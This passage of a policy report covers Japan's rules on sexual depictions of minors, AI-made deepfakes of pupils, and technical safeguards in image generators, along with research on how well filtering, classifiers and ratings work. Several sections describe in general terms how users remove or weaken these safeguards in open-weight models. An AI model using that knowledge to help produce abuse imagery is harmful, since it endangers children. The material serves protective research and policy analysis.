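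Some critics of Japan also claim more than their evidence supports. *An Analysis of the Japanese viewpoint on regulatory policy* asserts that virtual child pornography made in Japan has frequently influenced sexual crimes against children in Japan and abroad. Its research can't establish what caused those crimes, because it analysed how parliament revised the child pornography law.

The evidence is too weak to prove that a ban prevents abuse, or that lawful drawings prevent it by giving people a substitute. The most direct experiment would be unethical because it would expose people to the material and record who later offended. Researchers could instead follow large groups over time or compare countries before and after a change in law. Findings about comics still might not apply to AI, because users can request new images without limit.

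### What UN bodies asked of Japan

In 2010 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the main treaty on children's rights, urged Japan to criminalise possession of child pornography. The 2014 revision largely met that request, but the disagreement over drawings continued.

Maud de Boer-Buquicchio, the UN expert on the sale and sexual exploitation of children, visited Japan in October 2015 and called for a ban on manga with extreme content involving children. In 2019 the Committee asked Japan to criminalise images that represent children, or people who mainly look like children, in explicit sexual activity, and to make possessing them a crime too.

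Japan responded that same year to draft guidelines on the relevant treaty, arguing that images of non-existent children don't directly violate a real child's rights and that governments should keep restrictions on expression to a minimum. The Committee's recommendations carry weight but, unlike a court ruling, do not bind Japan.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, requires states to criminalise online child abuse material but lets them limit the offence to material showing an existing person, which is compatible with Japan's position. Countries therefore still don't agree that international law requires a ban on every sexual drawing of a minor.

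### Altered photographs of real pupils

AI has made it easy for pupils to harm other pupils with sexual images, even if they can't draw and have no access to abuse images. Japanese police handled 123 cases of AI-made sexual images of real children in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 in the first half of 2025 and 114 in all of 2025, according to Jiji Press's *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026).

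Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026) reports that 79 of the victims were junior high school pupils, 38 were in high school and three were in elementary school. In 83 cases, about two-thirds of the total, the suspects attended the same school as the victim. Four cases involved strangers who had secretly photographed children in public.

These figures cover only cases that reached the police, so a rise could partly reflect more reporting. Many victims may not know that an image exists, and police warned in a February summary that there could be hidden cases. By the end of June, police had referred only two suspects from the 2026 cases to prosecutors, though other investigations were continuing.

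Schools are also a source of the photographs. In a March 2026 notice, the education ministry mentioned misuse of pictures from school events and graduation albums. It asked education authorities to use its awareness materials to keep pupils from becoming victims or offenders.

Japan's existing child pornography law can apply to AI-made sexual images of real children. On 4 June 2026 the Nagoya District Court sentenced a former elementary school teacher to three and a half years in prison for possessing AI-made sexual images of girls, among other offences. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* describes this as the first time a Japanese court had applied the law to possession of sexual deepfakes. The judge found that someone had used an image-editing website to make the images from photographs of pupils. Because the sentence also covered the other offences,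 it doesn't show what punishment the AI images alone would bring.

The ruling goes further than the earlier computer graphics case. The designer in that case had copied photographs that already showed a child in a way the law forbids, whereas an AI tool can add an invented body to an innocent picture. The district court still treated the result as an image of a real child, though a higher court could disagree.

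In early August, police arrested a 32-year-old office worker on suspicion of altering photographs of a 12-year-old pupil and sharing the results online. Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images* reports that the online community where he allegedly shared them had more than 1,000 people. News On Japan's *Man Arrested for Allegedly Posting AI-Generated Obscene Images* reports that the suspect admitted the allegations and that police had also referred an 18-year-old high school pupil to prosecutors.

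Images of wholly invented people fall under different rules. In April 2025, Tokyo police arrested four people on suspicion of selling obscene AI-generated pictures of adult women who did not exist. Police used Article 175, which requires no identifiable victim. The article could also apply to realistic images of fictional minors, but only if the images are obscene and someone distributes them.

### Tottori's ordinance

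Tottori Prefecture acted before the Nagoya ruling. Since 1 April 2025, its youth ordinance has banned anyone from making or supplying child pornography of young people in the prefecture. According to the prefecture's leaflet, the ban covers sexual images made by altering a real minor's face with AI.

In a request to the justice minister that month, Tottori also complained that police did not always enforce the child pornography law strictly against such images. It asked the government to make clear that an AI image counts as child pornography if viewers can recognise a real child's face, and to consider punishing people who create an electronic file, not just those who produce a physical object.

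In the computer graphics case, Japan's Supreme Court treated the hard disk holding the files as the child pornography. A hosted image generator may keep a picture on its own computers rather than the user's, so prosecutors could find it harder to identify a physical object that the user produced.

The first version of Tottori's ordinance banned the conduct but gave victims no quick way to get an image deleted. In June 2025 the prefecture added a power to order people to delete or destroy images, with an administrative fine of up to 50,000 yen for those who disobey, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *生成AIで作られた偽の児童ポルノ、鳥取県が削除を命令できるように条例改正へ…違反者に5万円以下の過料* (2025). The prefectural assembly approved the change with the conditions that officials use objective and transparent criteria, help victims quickly and try to stop images from spreading.

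A deletion order cannot remove copies that other people have already saved. A small prefecture will also struggle to enforce a modest fine against someone elsewhere in Japan, and will struggle even more against a foreign website.

Of the 400 residents who answered the prefecture's online questionnaire, 93.5% supported the ban or leaned towards it, according to results published in February 2025. The question described the images as similar to child pornography, which probably encouraged agreement. In public comments published in a separate report, some people thought defamation law was the proper remedy. Others argued that a youth ordinance was the wrong tool because adults can be victims too. The second criticism is fair, because the new clause doesn't cover the same altered photograph if the person in it is 18.

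In a ChildFund Japan survey of 1,200 people in early 2026, 59.3% wanted to ban all sexual content depicting children, whether real or fictional, and 10.3% wanted to keep the present rule. Interviewers visited a nationwide sample of households, so the result deserves more weight than an open online poll. But the question did not distinguish manga drawings from photorealistic images, and people might answer differently about each.

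The charity's legal proposal is narrower than the majority view. It would make the child pornography law cover any image that uses a real child's face or part of a real child's body. The charity's director, Katsuhiko Takeda, said in a June 2025 interview that earlier discussions of reform had met objections from people who wanted to protect imaginary worlds in the name of free expression. A rule about real children's faces would protect pupils without settling the older dispute over drawings.

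The national government has relied mainly on existing law. As 国会まるごとナビ points out, Kiuchi's answer to parliament in May 2025 included no deadline for helping a victim and no explanation of what findings would lead the government to propose a new law.

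## Building restrictions into an image generator

Some laws ban making an image, not just selling it to the wrong person, so a provider has to control what its generator can produce. The provider can act when it chooses the training images, when it trains the model, when a request arrives and when a picture is finished. It can also enforce account rules and report users to the authorities.

| Where the provider acts | What it helps prevent | Cost to lawful use | Once people can download the model |
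|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training images | Skill at drawing the subjects left out | Related lawful subjects may come out worse | Lasts until someone trains the model further |
| Training | Sexual pictures nobody asked for, and some that people did | Nudity in art or medicine may suffer | Lasts until someone trains the model further |
| Checking the request | Plain requests for banned material | Refuses innocent requests that resemble banned ones | User can remove it |
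| Checking the finished picture | Banned pictures, however the user worded the request | Refuses some lawful pictures, such as those of young-looking adults | User can remove it |
| Account rules and reporting | Repeated misuse by the same person | Less privacy, and some wrongful suspensions | The maker can't see what users do |

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Many early image generators learned from LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links and captions that the German non-profit LAION had collected from the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. Thiel (2023) described the findings in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

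According to the AI Incident Database, most American institutions may not lawfully view CSAM even to confirm what it is, so researchers often rely on hashing. Software converts each picture into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Thiel's team identified more than 1,000 abuse images after checking only part of the LAION-5B dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The true number was almost certainly higher, because hashing also misses uncatalogued abuse images.

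Messages on LAION's chat server show that its leaders had known the dataset might include such material. LAION took its datasets down after the report, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. This did not affect copies that developers already had. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it.

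It also did not affect models that developers had already trained. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford researchers urged people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them. The researchers also wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older open-weight model for download.

A thousand child sexual abuse images in a training set of five billion is one in five million. Developers have to remove them because the law requires it and because images of children's abuse should not be reused. But removing them probably won't stop a model from making new abuse images, because it can combine what it learned from adult sexual pictures with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children.

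### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

In April 2024, the American child-safety non-profit Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human launched a set of voluntary commitments called Safety by Design. Companies that sign up promise to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data and to address the risk of having "depictions of children alongside adult sexual content" in the data for image, video and audio generators.

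A company can build restrictions into an image generator by leaving out either sexual content or children. A general-purpose provider will usually find it easier to leave out sexual content, but a provider that wants to sell lawful adult images would have to leave out children instead.

Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, set out what eleven signatories had done by April 2025. Among the companies that described their training data:

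- **Google** matches hashes and uses classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. In 2025 it found CSAM in data it was preparing for training and reported it.
- **Meta** filters its datasets except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from sites with standard protections against CSAM.
- **Mistral AI** removes all nudity before training, but relies on another company for image generation.
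- **Metaphysic**, which makes video for film studios, separates sexual content from pictures of children. It puts the accuracy of its sexual-content detector at about 95%, and says its tools for estimating age generally do worse.
- **Civitai and Invoke** train no models of their own, so they have no training images to clean.

Metaphysic's answer matches the commitment most closely. Google and Meta describe removing CSAM but don't say whether they also separate lawful adult material from pictures of children. A site such as Civitai can fully meet the commitment while hosting models whose makers never signed it.

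The companies supplied these accounts, and Thorn did not audit them. Thorn has also released a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and argues that technical standards like this would allow outside audits.

### Testing whether removal works

Researchers can't lawfully test the separation principle on the material it is meant to prevent, so they use harmless substitutes. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. Once it had enough examples of each, the model could produce blonde people in glasses.

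The most thorough test of removing images of children from training data is *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best method detected 94% of the images that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that didn't. In a dataset of two billion images, 7% of them showing children, it would miss about eight million images of children.

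The researchers then trained models from scratch on datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million images, with and without this kind of filtering. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset. They chose a child wearing glasses as their substitute for CSAM because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. Human raters judged the results.

Filtering made the combination only slightly harder to produce. The researchers needed at most 12 requests to have a 95% chance of getting a picture that raters accepted. If each request is equally likely to succeed, 12 requests implies a success rate of about 22%. The people in the pictures looked several years older than those from the unfiltered models. The model with the larger dataset took fewer requests, which suggests that filtering would protect commercial models, which are trained on billions of images,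 even less.

Better detection would help a hosted service, but it wouldn't be enough for an open-weight model. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues asked an existing model for a Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. The model never produced it. After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight models.

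The researchers acknowledge that glasses are an imperfect substitute for CSAM, which is more complex and may not show a face at all. A model might therefore be better or worse at producing CSAM than glasses. The study also tested only filtering, whereas a hosted provider would normally check requests and pictures as well.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the other option, leaving unsafe pictures out of the training data. They trained the same model on datasets containing between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images, then generated 10,000 pictures with each version. Nine-tenths of the requests were attempts to get unsafe output. "Unsafe" covered violence, self-harm and other subjects as well as sex, and did not correspond to any legal definition.

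| Training images | Share of output judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe, the level in the original dataset | 20.6% |
| None that the main classifier flagged | 16.6% |
| None that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |

Sexual content and nudity were among the categories most affected by the training images, so filtering is better suited to this problem than to hateful pictures. For ordinary requests, about 1% of the output was unsafe however the researchers filtered the data, so a user who never asks for anything unsafe would probably not notice the difference.

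With the cleanest dataset, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues think the model was combining elements of individually safe pictures into unsafe ones, much as Kale's model put glasses on blonde people. When they replaced the part of the model that interprets requests with a version designed for safety, unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering caused no measurable loss of quality, while Creţu and colleagues found that one filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds and that filtered models made mothers look older. These findings may not conflict, because Friedrich's main filter removed only 1.2% of the images, while Creţu's removed more than a quarter. Standard quality scores also did not reflect most of the changes that Creţu's raters noticed, so Friedrich's model may have had small losses that its scores did not show.

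Creţu and colleagues also describe an earlier project that left all images of people out of the training data. Its developers could not get the model to draw people, even in harmless images. Such a model might suit a wallpaper designer, but few others would pay for it.

### How a rating for readers becomes a signal to the model

Developers of anime-style generators have labels that most other developers lack. Fans on some image boards have described millions of drawings in detail, including each one's age rating, much as pixiv's users label works R-18. Readers use these ratings to know what to expect, and developers also include them in training captions.

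The use of fans' descriptions predates today's generators. *Towards the Automatic Anime Characters Creation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) used software to predict 34 features of drawings from a site that didn't supply tags.

Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) explain the current practice in the technical report for an open-weight anime model. They used a board with more than eight million drawings and gave the age rating a fixed place in each caption. Other developers pass the rating on less directly. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a process in which a language model receives the board's rating as background when it writes a new caption for each drawing.

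During ordinary training, developers adjust the model's weights to match pictures with captions. Explicit drawings have one rating in their captions and all-ages drawings have another, so the model links each rating to the features its drawings share. Including a rating in a request then makes those features more likely to appear, and telling the model to avoid the rating makes them less likely.

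Park and colleagues found that a routine training step interfered with using rating labels to restrict explicit images. Developers often delete random words from captions so that a model doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. If they delete the rating, an explicit drawing is left with a caption that doesn't mark it as explicit, and the model learns to make such pictures when users haven't asked for them. Park's team saw this happen, so they stopped deleting words that marked provocative content. They report that steering the model away from those words, or blocking them, then effectively prevented inappropriate pictures.

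That finding is about accidents, which an 18+ label is also good at preventing. The rating is much weaker against someone who wants an explicit picture, for several reasons:

- It changes how likely a feature is but forbids nothing, so some pictures will still come out wrong.
- The rest of the request also affects the result, and can outweigh the rating.
- Whoever controls the request chooses the rating. On a downloaded model, that is the user.
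- It covers only how explicit a drawing is, and gives no information about whether the person in it is real or has consented.

Accurate ratings also help a model make explicit pictures on demand, because it learns from them which pictures are explicit. This is useful to a provider that wants to serve adults, but it is one reason not to treat the rating as a safeguard in itself.

The signal also depends on people labelling accurately, because an explicit drawing with an all-ages rating weakens the link between that rating and harmless pictures. FANBOX's card rules have given some artists a reason to avoid the R-18 setting. If many did so, and developers trained on their work, the next models would learn from less reliable labels.

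A hosted service could add an all-ages rating to every request by default and let users choose a different rating once they pass an age check. This would be the closest equivalent to Japan's 18+ label inside a generator, but the service would still have to inspect each image before releasing it.

### Training a model to avoid sexual output

Developers can also change a finished model by rewarding it for harmless pictures and penalising it for sexual ones. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) tested this on an older open-weight model with 4,703 requests designed to bring out inappropriate content. A detector found 646 nude body parts in the pictures made before the extra training and 15 in those made afterwards, fewer than with most earlier methods.

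According to the paper, such strict suppression may also affect related lawful pictures. A model that avoids nudity too strongly could do badly at classical sculpture or medical illustration. The test used a fixed set of requests, so it doesn't show how the model would handle people who kept trying new ones.

*Pristine Models* (2026) proposes building the separation in during training. Developers direct what the model learns from unsafe images into one part of it and keep generally useful knowledge in another, then remove the unsafe part. The resulting model made far fewer unsafe pictures than one trained on everything, and better pictures than one trained only on safe images.

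This design could suit a provider that offers both all-ages and adult services, because the provider could keep the removable part for verified adults only. A provider releasing open weights would have to leave that part out of the files. The design makes removal cleaner, but it doesn't by itself stop someone from retraining the model to do the same things.

### Checking requests and pictures

A hosted service can refuse a request before generating an image. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes one common method, which compares the meaning of the request with a stored set of unsafe requests and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. The provider sets the similarity threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more innocent ones, such as a question about breastfeeding or a scene from a Greek myth.

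Comparing meanings should cause fewer absurd mistakes than FANBOX's apparent word search, but it still checks only text. If a service lets people upload photographs, the text of a request may seem innocent without the accompanying picture, so the provider has to check both. Determined users can sometimes evade any of these safeguards.

The provider can then check the finished picture for problems that weren't apparent from the prompt. Hash matching is of limited use because it recognises only known images, and a generator makes new ones. The provider needs classifiers that estimate whether a picture is sexual, how old the person looks and perhaps whether the person is famous.

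Classifiers differ in what they label unsafe. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four of them on the pictures from one model, the share labelled unsafe ranged from about 9% to 19%. A provider could therefore double or halve its refusals by switching classifiers. Its published policy might stay the same, so users would have no way of knowing why the service had changed.

*Pristine Models* also points to the drawbacks of relying on this check alone. If a model often makes unsafe pictures, the service has to keep discarding and regenerating them, and the classifier has to catch every one. Training the model to make fewer unsafe pictures saves computing time and leaves fewer for the classifier to miss.

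Of all the measures, this check is the most like an editor deciding whether a comic needs an 18+ mark. If the classifier finds a sexual picture of an adult who is plainly invented, the service can label it 18+ and show it only to users who have proved their age. The service needs to refuse only when the person may be real or may be a minor. Providers that use the classifier only to block pictures lose lawful ones that they could have labelled.

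### Account rules and reports

Refusing a request doesn't stop the same person from trying again, so hosted services also track their users. They can warn or suspend people, and some direct those who seek illegal material to sources of help. In the United States, a platform that becomes aware of CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police.

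NCMEC received more than 440,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, according to Kale and colleagues. That figure doesn't measure how many pictures people generated, because companies also report abuse images they find in training data, as Google did. A single such discovery could lead to many reports.

A rule in the terms of service doesn't protect a provider from criminal liability if the provider does little else to prevent misuse. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which examines German law, warns that an explicit ban on CSAM can count against the provider because it shows that the provider foresaw the risk. Hosting the model abroad may not protect the provider either. The paper recommends continuous monitoring and favours hosted models over downloadable ones because providers can still moderate hosted models after release.

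Monitoring somewhat reduces lawful users' privacy, since the service has to examine and perhaps store their requests. People may reasonably hesitate to request lawful adult pictures from a company that keeps a record under their name. A mistaken report can also lead the police to investigate an innocent person, so a provider should have a trained person review each case before reporting it, even though this exposes staff to disturbing material.

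### Permission to test

The law against CSAM also makes it hard to test whether these measures work. Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it. In the United States, a developer who deliberately asks a model for CSAM breaks the law, even if the aim is to fix the model. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test substitute subjects and others avoid such testing entirely.

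One paper compares what different groups may do under mainly American law. AI companies can use hashes of known abuse images, but generally can't hold the images or train on them. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold them but can't ask a model to make new ones. Police can do all of this, though they may lack the money or expertise to assess image generators. The organisations that most need to know whether a generator can produce abuse images therefore can't test it themselves.

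Britain has tried to solve this with a new defence. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested models for CSAM, non-consensual intimate imagery or extreme pornography. The government proposed letting ministers authorise particular organisations to test for all three. The BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that these organisations could include technology firms and child-safety charities, and that they could assess models before release.

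The defence became section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but no one can use it until both Houses of Parliament approve detailed regulations. In the House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), the government promised strict safeguards for testers and said that breaking the conditions could become a crime.

A year later the defence was still not in operation, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026). Two of the authors work only at the UK AI Security Institute, so they are well placed to know. Mai, Heine and colleagues found no comparable exemption in American federal or state law. In the EU, permission still depends on national law.

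The delay matters more now that the EU expects providers to show that their safeguards "demonstrably" work. A company can give regulators results from tests on glasses or other substitutes, but it can't be sure those results carry over to real abuse material. Authorised testing would give much better evidence. It would also create illegal images and expose people to them, so there is good reason to limit it to a few well-supervised organisations.

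Some tests work without generating any images. Mai and colleagues describe research that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether an add-on specialises in abuse images. A model-sharing site could use such a test to screen uploads. So far the methods recognise broad categories of harm, but can't reliably tell whether someone built a model to make intimate images of a particular woman.

### After people download the model

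Leaving material out of an open-weight model's training data is a more lasting restriction than any filter, because users have to do more than switch something off to undo it. Friedrich and colleagues see this as a reason to put more effort into the training data for downloadable models.

This protection can wear off even without deliberate misuse. Friedrich and colleagues further trained their models on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe. The cleanest model's rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost the rate of the most contaminated model before the extra training. The researchers suspect that the model became better at drawing everything. An artist who further trains a model only to get nicer landscapes could therefore weaken a safeguard without knowing it.

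The models with cleaner training data stayed safer than the others after the same treatment, so the work on that data helped. But a maker that tests a model only before release can't assume the result applies to versions people later build from it. A company that improves an open-weight model and offers it as a hosted service also needs to test its own version.

Researchers are trying to build models that stop working properly when someone trains them for a harmful purpose. Kale and colleagues consider this promising but point out that many of the methods need examples of the material they are meant to block. An ideal method would also let people train a model on lawful adult images, or on ordinary pictures of children, while preventing them from combining the two, a problem hardly anyone has worked on.

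Makers can also ask for contact details before a download or build an invisible watermark into every picture, though neither measure prevents someone from making a picture. Contact details record who obtained the files but don't control what happens to them afterwards. A watermark could help police work out which model made an image on a seized computer, although Mai and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether it survives further training of the model.

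This is a strong argument for keeping the most capable image models on hosted services, but doing so could make it harder for outsiders to check the safeguards. Creţu and colleagues could show how little filtering achieves because they had a public model design and public datasets. Friedrich and colleagues also relied on public data. If every provider kept its models and data private, outsiders would have to trust providers' claims that the safeguards worked, much as Thorn had to when it collected the companies' reports.

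## Measuring whether the restrictions work

Tokyo designated six publications in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024. The number could be that low because publishers label nearly everything they should, or because officials rarely check. Counts of AI-made abuse images are just as hard to interpret, since a rise can mean more images or better detection.

"Do the restrictions work?" can mean any of four questions, and their answers can differ. For example, an accurately labelled comic can still reach a 15-year-old, and keeping it from all 15-year-olds may not make anyone safer.

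| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Closest figure in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Are works labelled? | A random sample of sexual works, and the share with a label | Designations of unlabelled works |
| Are minors kept from them? | Supervised test purchases by minors, and repeated surveys of what minors have seen | Checks on shops' shelves |
| Is prohibited material prevented? | Authorised tests of a generator and random audits of its output | Police cases, which show only failures |
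| Is anyone safer? | Rates of harm in similar places with and without the restriction | National crime statistics |

### Tokyo's designations since 1964

According to the city's guide to the procedure, staff generally buy candidate titles where minors can easily pick them up and read them. The count therefore leaves out most labelled books, books on adult shelves and anything people read on a phone.

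The early figures below come from the publishers' associations' history. The recent ones come from Tokyo's 2023 list, a petition by the free-expression group AFEE, and minutes of Fukui Prefecture's advisory council.

| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 1964 | Tokyo's first designations | 8 |
| Mid-1960s | One year's decisions in 22 prefectures | 3,435 |
| About 1976 | One year's decisions nationwide | 7,612 |
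| Calendar 2023 | Tokyo's designations | 4 |
| Fiscal 2023 | Tokyo's designations | 6 |
| September to November 2024 | Videos and similar items under Fukui's automatic rule | 2,942 |

The national totals count a magazine again each time a prefecture designates an issue. The 7,612 decisions around 1976 concerned only 238 magazines, an average of 32 each. Fukui designated almost 500 times as many items in three months as Tokyo did in a year, mostly because of Fukui's automatic rule. The difference is little evidence of what minors in either place can obtain.

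According to AFEE, six titles is less than 4% of Tokyo's peak, so the peak must have been above 150 designations a year. AFEE campaigns to change the ordinance, but its count for fiscal 2023 matches the city's records. Tokyo's designations in 2023 were numbered 4344 to 4347. If the numbering began in 1964, the city has averaged about 74 a year.

### Compliance, falling print sales or weak enforcement

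The fall in designations is good news if publishers now label the kind of book that officials used to designate. The mix of titles fits this explanation. AFEE counted only one title aimed at men among the six, although it thinks the system was originally meant mainly for men's material. Publishers of men's sexual comics have had a label to use since 1991 and probably put it on most of their explicit titles. A yearly count of labelled titles would test this explanation, because the count should have risen as designations fell.

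Japanese print sales have also fallen since their peak of about 2.66 trillion yen in 1996. By 2024 they were down to 1.006 trillion yen, according to 東京都書店商業組合, the Tokyo booksellers' cooperative. Designations fell by much more than this 62%, so shrinking sales probably explain only part of their decline.

Digital comic sales grew 6% in 2024, to 512 billion yen. Tokyo hasn't restricted e-books the way it has print, so the number of designations could drop to zero even if minors read just as much sexual material on their phones.

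Weak enforcement is harder to judge. The city is clearly still checking shops. Staff inspected them on 13 days between December 2024 and July 2025, according to the city's activity records, and bought 97 titles in about four weeks in spring 2026. But much of the city's effort now goes into online safety. From May to July 2025, it held 418 classes for children and parents on online dangers, with 74,970 participants, and inspected shops on five days.

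The most useful missing figure is how many titles officials examined each year. Six designations out of 1,000 titles would suggest that publishers were labelling well, while six out of 50 would suggest that many were not. Compliance and the move away from print both look like better explanations than neglect, but without that figure nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Checks on shops and surveys of minors

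In fiscal 2020, volunteers working with the city checked 3,337 shops. Only 168 stocked labelled works, and 159 of those (95%) kept them on separate shelves. Excluding specialist video and game shops, 100 of the remaining 105 passed the wrapping check. A slightly smaller share, 163 of 181 shops, displayed a sign about under-18s where they should have.

Only six shops had a designated title. All six had wrapped it, but one had not shelved it separately. Complaints and reports about designated titles led to one inspection that year, which found no such title in the shop.

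These results are good, and much better than in 2000, when officials found mixed shelves in convenience stores, though there is no percentage from that survey for comparison. Perhaps more striking, 95% of the shops sold no labelled works at all. The convenience chains had dropped adult magazines the year before, which probably did more to keep them out of children's sight than any divider.

The volunteers recorded shelves, wrapping and signs, but they didn't test whether a clerk would sell a labelled comic to a 16-year-old. A test purchase, in which a supervised teenager tries to buy one, would show this. Regulators in several countries check alcohol and tobacco sales this way.

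Evidence about what minors have seen is weaker. The Japanese Association for Sex Education has surveyed young people roughly every six years since 1974, but mainly about their sexual behaviour and where they learn about sex. The government's yearly survey of children's internet use covers devices, habits and filtering. Neither survey was designed to show whether labels or separate shelves keep a particular kind of work from minors.

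A more direct measure comes from England, where the Children's Commissioner surveyed people aged 16 to 21 in May 2025, two months before Britain's age-check duties began. Seventy per cent had seen pornography before turning 18, up from 64% in a 2023 survey. This gives later surveys a baseline, but any effect will take years to appear, because the oldest respondents in the first of those surveys will have turned 18 before the checks began.

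### What Tokyo could not document

In July 2021 AFEE asked Tokyo for any documents from the previous ten years showing objectively that designation had improved young people's development. In August the city replied that it had neither produced nor obtained any. AFEE concludes that nobody has tested whether the system works.

The reply doesn't show that designation failed. "Healthy development" is vague, and it would be very hard to trace a change in it to designating six books a year. But the city could have measured a more direct effect, such as how often minors bought a designated title in the month before and the month after the decision.

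Tokyo had little legal reason to collect evidence on whether its restrictions worked. In the Takarajimasha case, the Tokyo High Court held in 2004 that society generally accepted that harmful publications damage young people's development. That was enough to justify restricting sales, but it does not show whether these restrictions reduce the damage.

### Pornography and sex crime in Japan

The best-known Japanese evidence on whether restricting pornography makes people safer is a 1999 study by Diamond and Uchiyama. In national police statistics, reported rapes fell from 4,677 in 1972 to 1,500 in 1995 as pornography spread. The number of juvenile offenders fell even faster, from 1,803 to 264, which is relevant because the youth ordinances are meant to protect juveniles from such material.

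Reported indecent assaults, by contrast, stayed below their 1972 level for most of the period but had risen above it by 1995, to 3,644. Diamond and Uchiyama treated the overall pattern as evidence against the claim that more pornography leads to more sex crime.

The fall in rapes doesn't show that pornography prevented them. Homicide in Japan fell by more than a third over the same period, which suggests that violence was declining for reasons unrelated to pornography. The study also used national totals, so it can't show whether people who saw more pornography committed fewer crimes.

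Pornography and the restrictions on it both spread between 1972 and 1995. Six more prefectures adopted youth ordinances after the vending machine dispute of 1976, and 13 had automatic designation by 1985. Supporters of the ordinances could therefore credit them with the fall in juvenile offending, using the same evidence as their opponents.

The later figures don't move in one direction either. Reported rapes rose to about 2,500 in 2003, fell below 1,000 in 2016 and reached about 3,900 in 2024, while the internet made pornography steadily easier to find. Part of the recent rise is due to law reform, because Parliament widened the offence in 2017 to cover male victims and more kinds of act, and in 2023 redefined it around lack of consent. A researcher could find a positive, negative or zero correlation between access to pornography and reported rapes by choosing different years.

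In a survey for Japan's police research institute, Uchiyama also questioned people arrested for rape and indecent assault in the late 1990s. About a third said they had wanted to try something they saw in a pornographic video. Campaigners for stricter rules cite this survey, as their opponents cite the 1999 study. It has the opposite weakness, because it covered only people who had been arrested, and some of them may have wanted something to blame.

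A better study is possible in Japan because prefectures introduced automatic designation at different times from 1977 onwards. Researchers could compare the change in juvenile sex offences in each prefecture after it adopted the rule with the change over the same period in prefectures that had not yet done so. Nationwide changes in policing or public attitudes would affect both groups, so they would distort the result much less. The result might still be inconclusive, since small prefectures record few offences and teenagers can shop across a border.

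### The Internet Watch Foundation's images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, identified 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The monthly average was therefore about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

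Sources differ slightly on the 2025 total. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives 4,512, while the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

The IWF's count covers only images that the charity assessed as criminal under British law and realistic enough to pass for photographs. The charity counts cartoons and other non-photographic images separately, and recorded only 81 AI-made ones in 2025. The total therefore consists almost entirely of realistic images and is of little use for judging the effects of manga.

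AI-made images were about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. The real share may be higher. IWF analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child it shows, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). They could easily mistake a convincing picture of an invented child for a photograph.

The count also depends on where the charity looks, since it searches for material as well as taking reports. IWF (2026) warns that its findings do not measure global prevalence. The number of images is not the number of victims either, because some people generate large sets showing the same child.

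Changes in searching are unlikely to explain the rise in videos from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF points out that developers released several open-source video generators in 2025 and that offenders quickly adopted them.

### NCMEC's reports

NCMEC, the US reporting centre, mainly counts reports from technology companies, each of which can contain many files. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports and 61.8 million files for 2025. Just under half of the 29.4 million images were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over the past 20 years.

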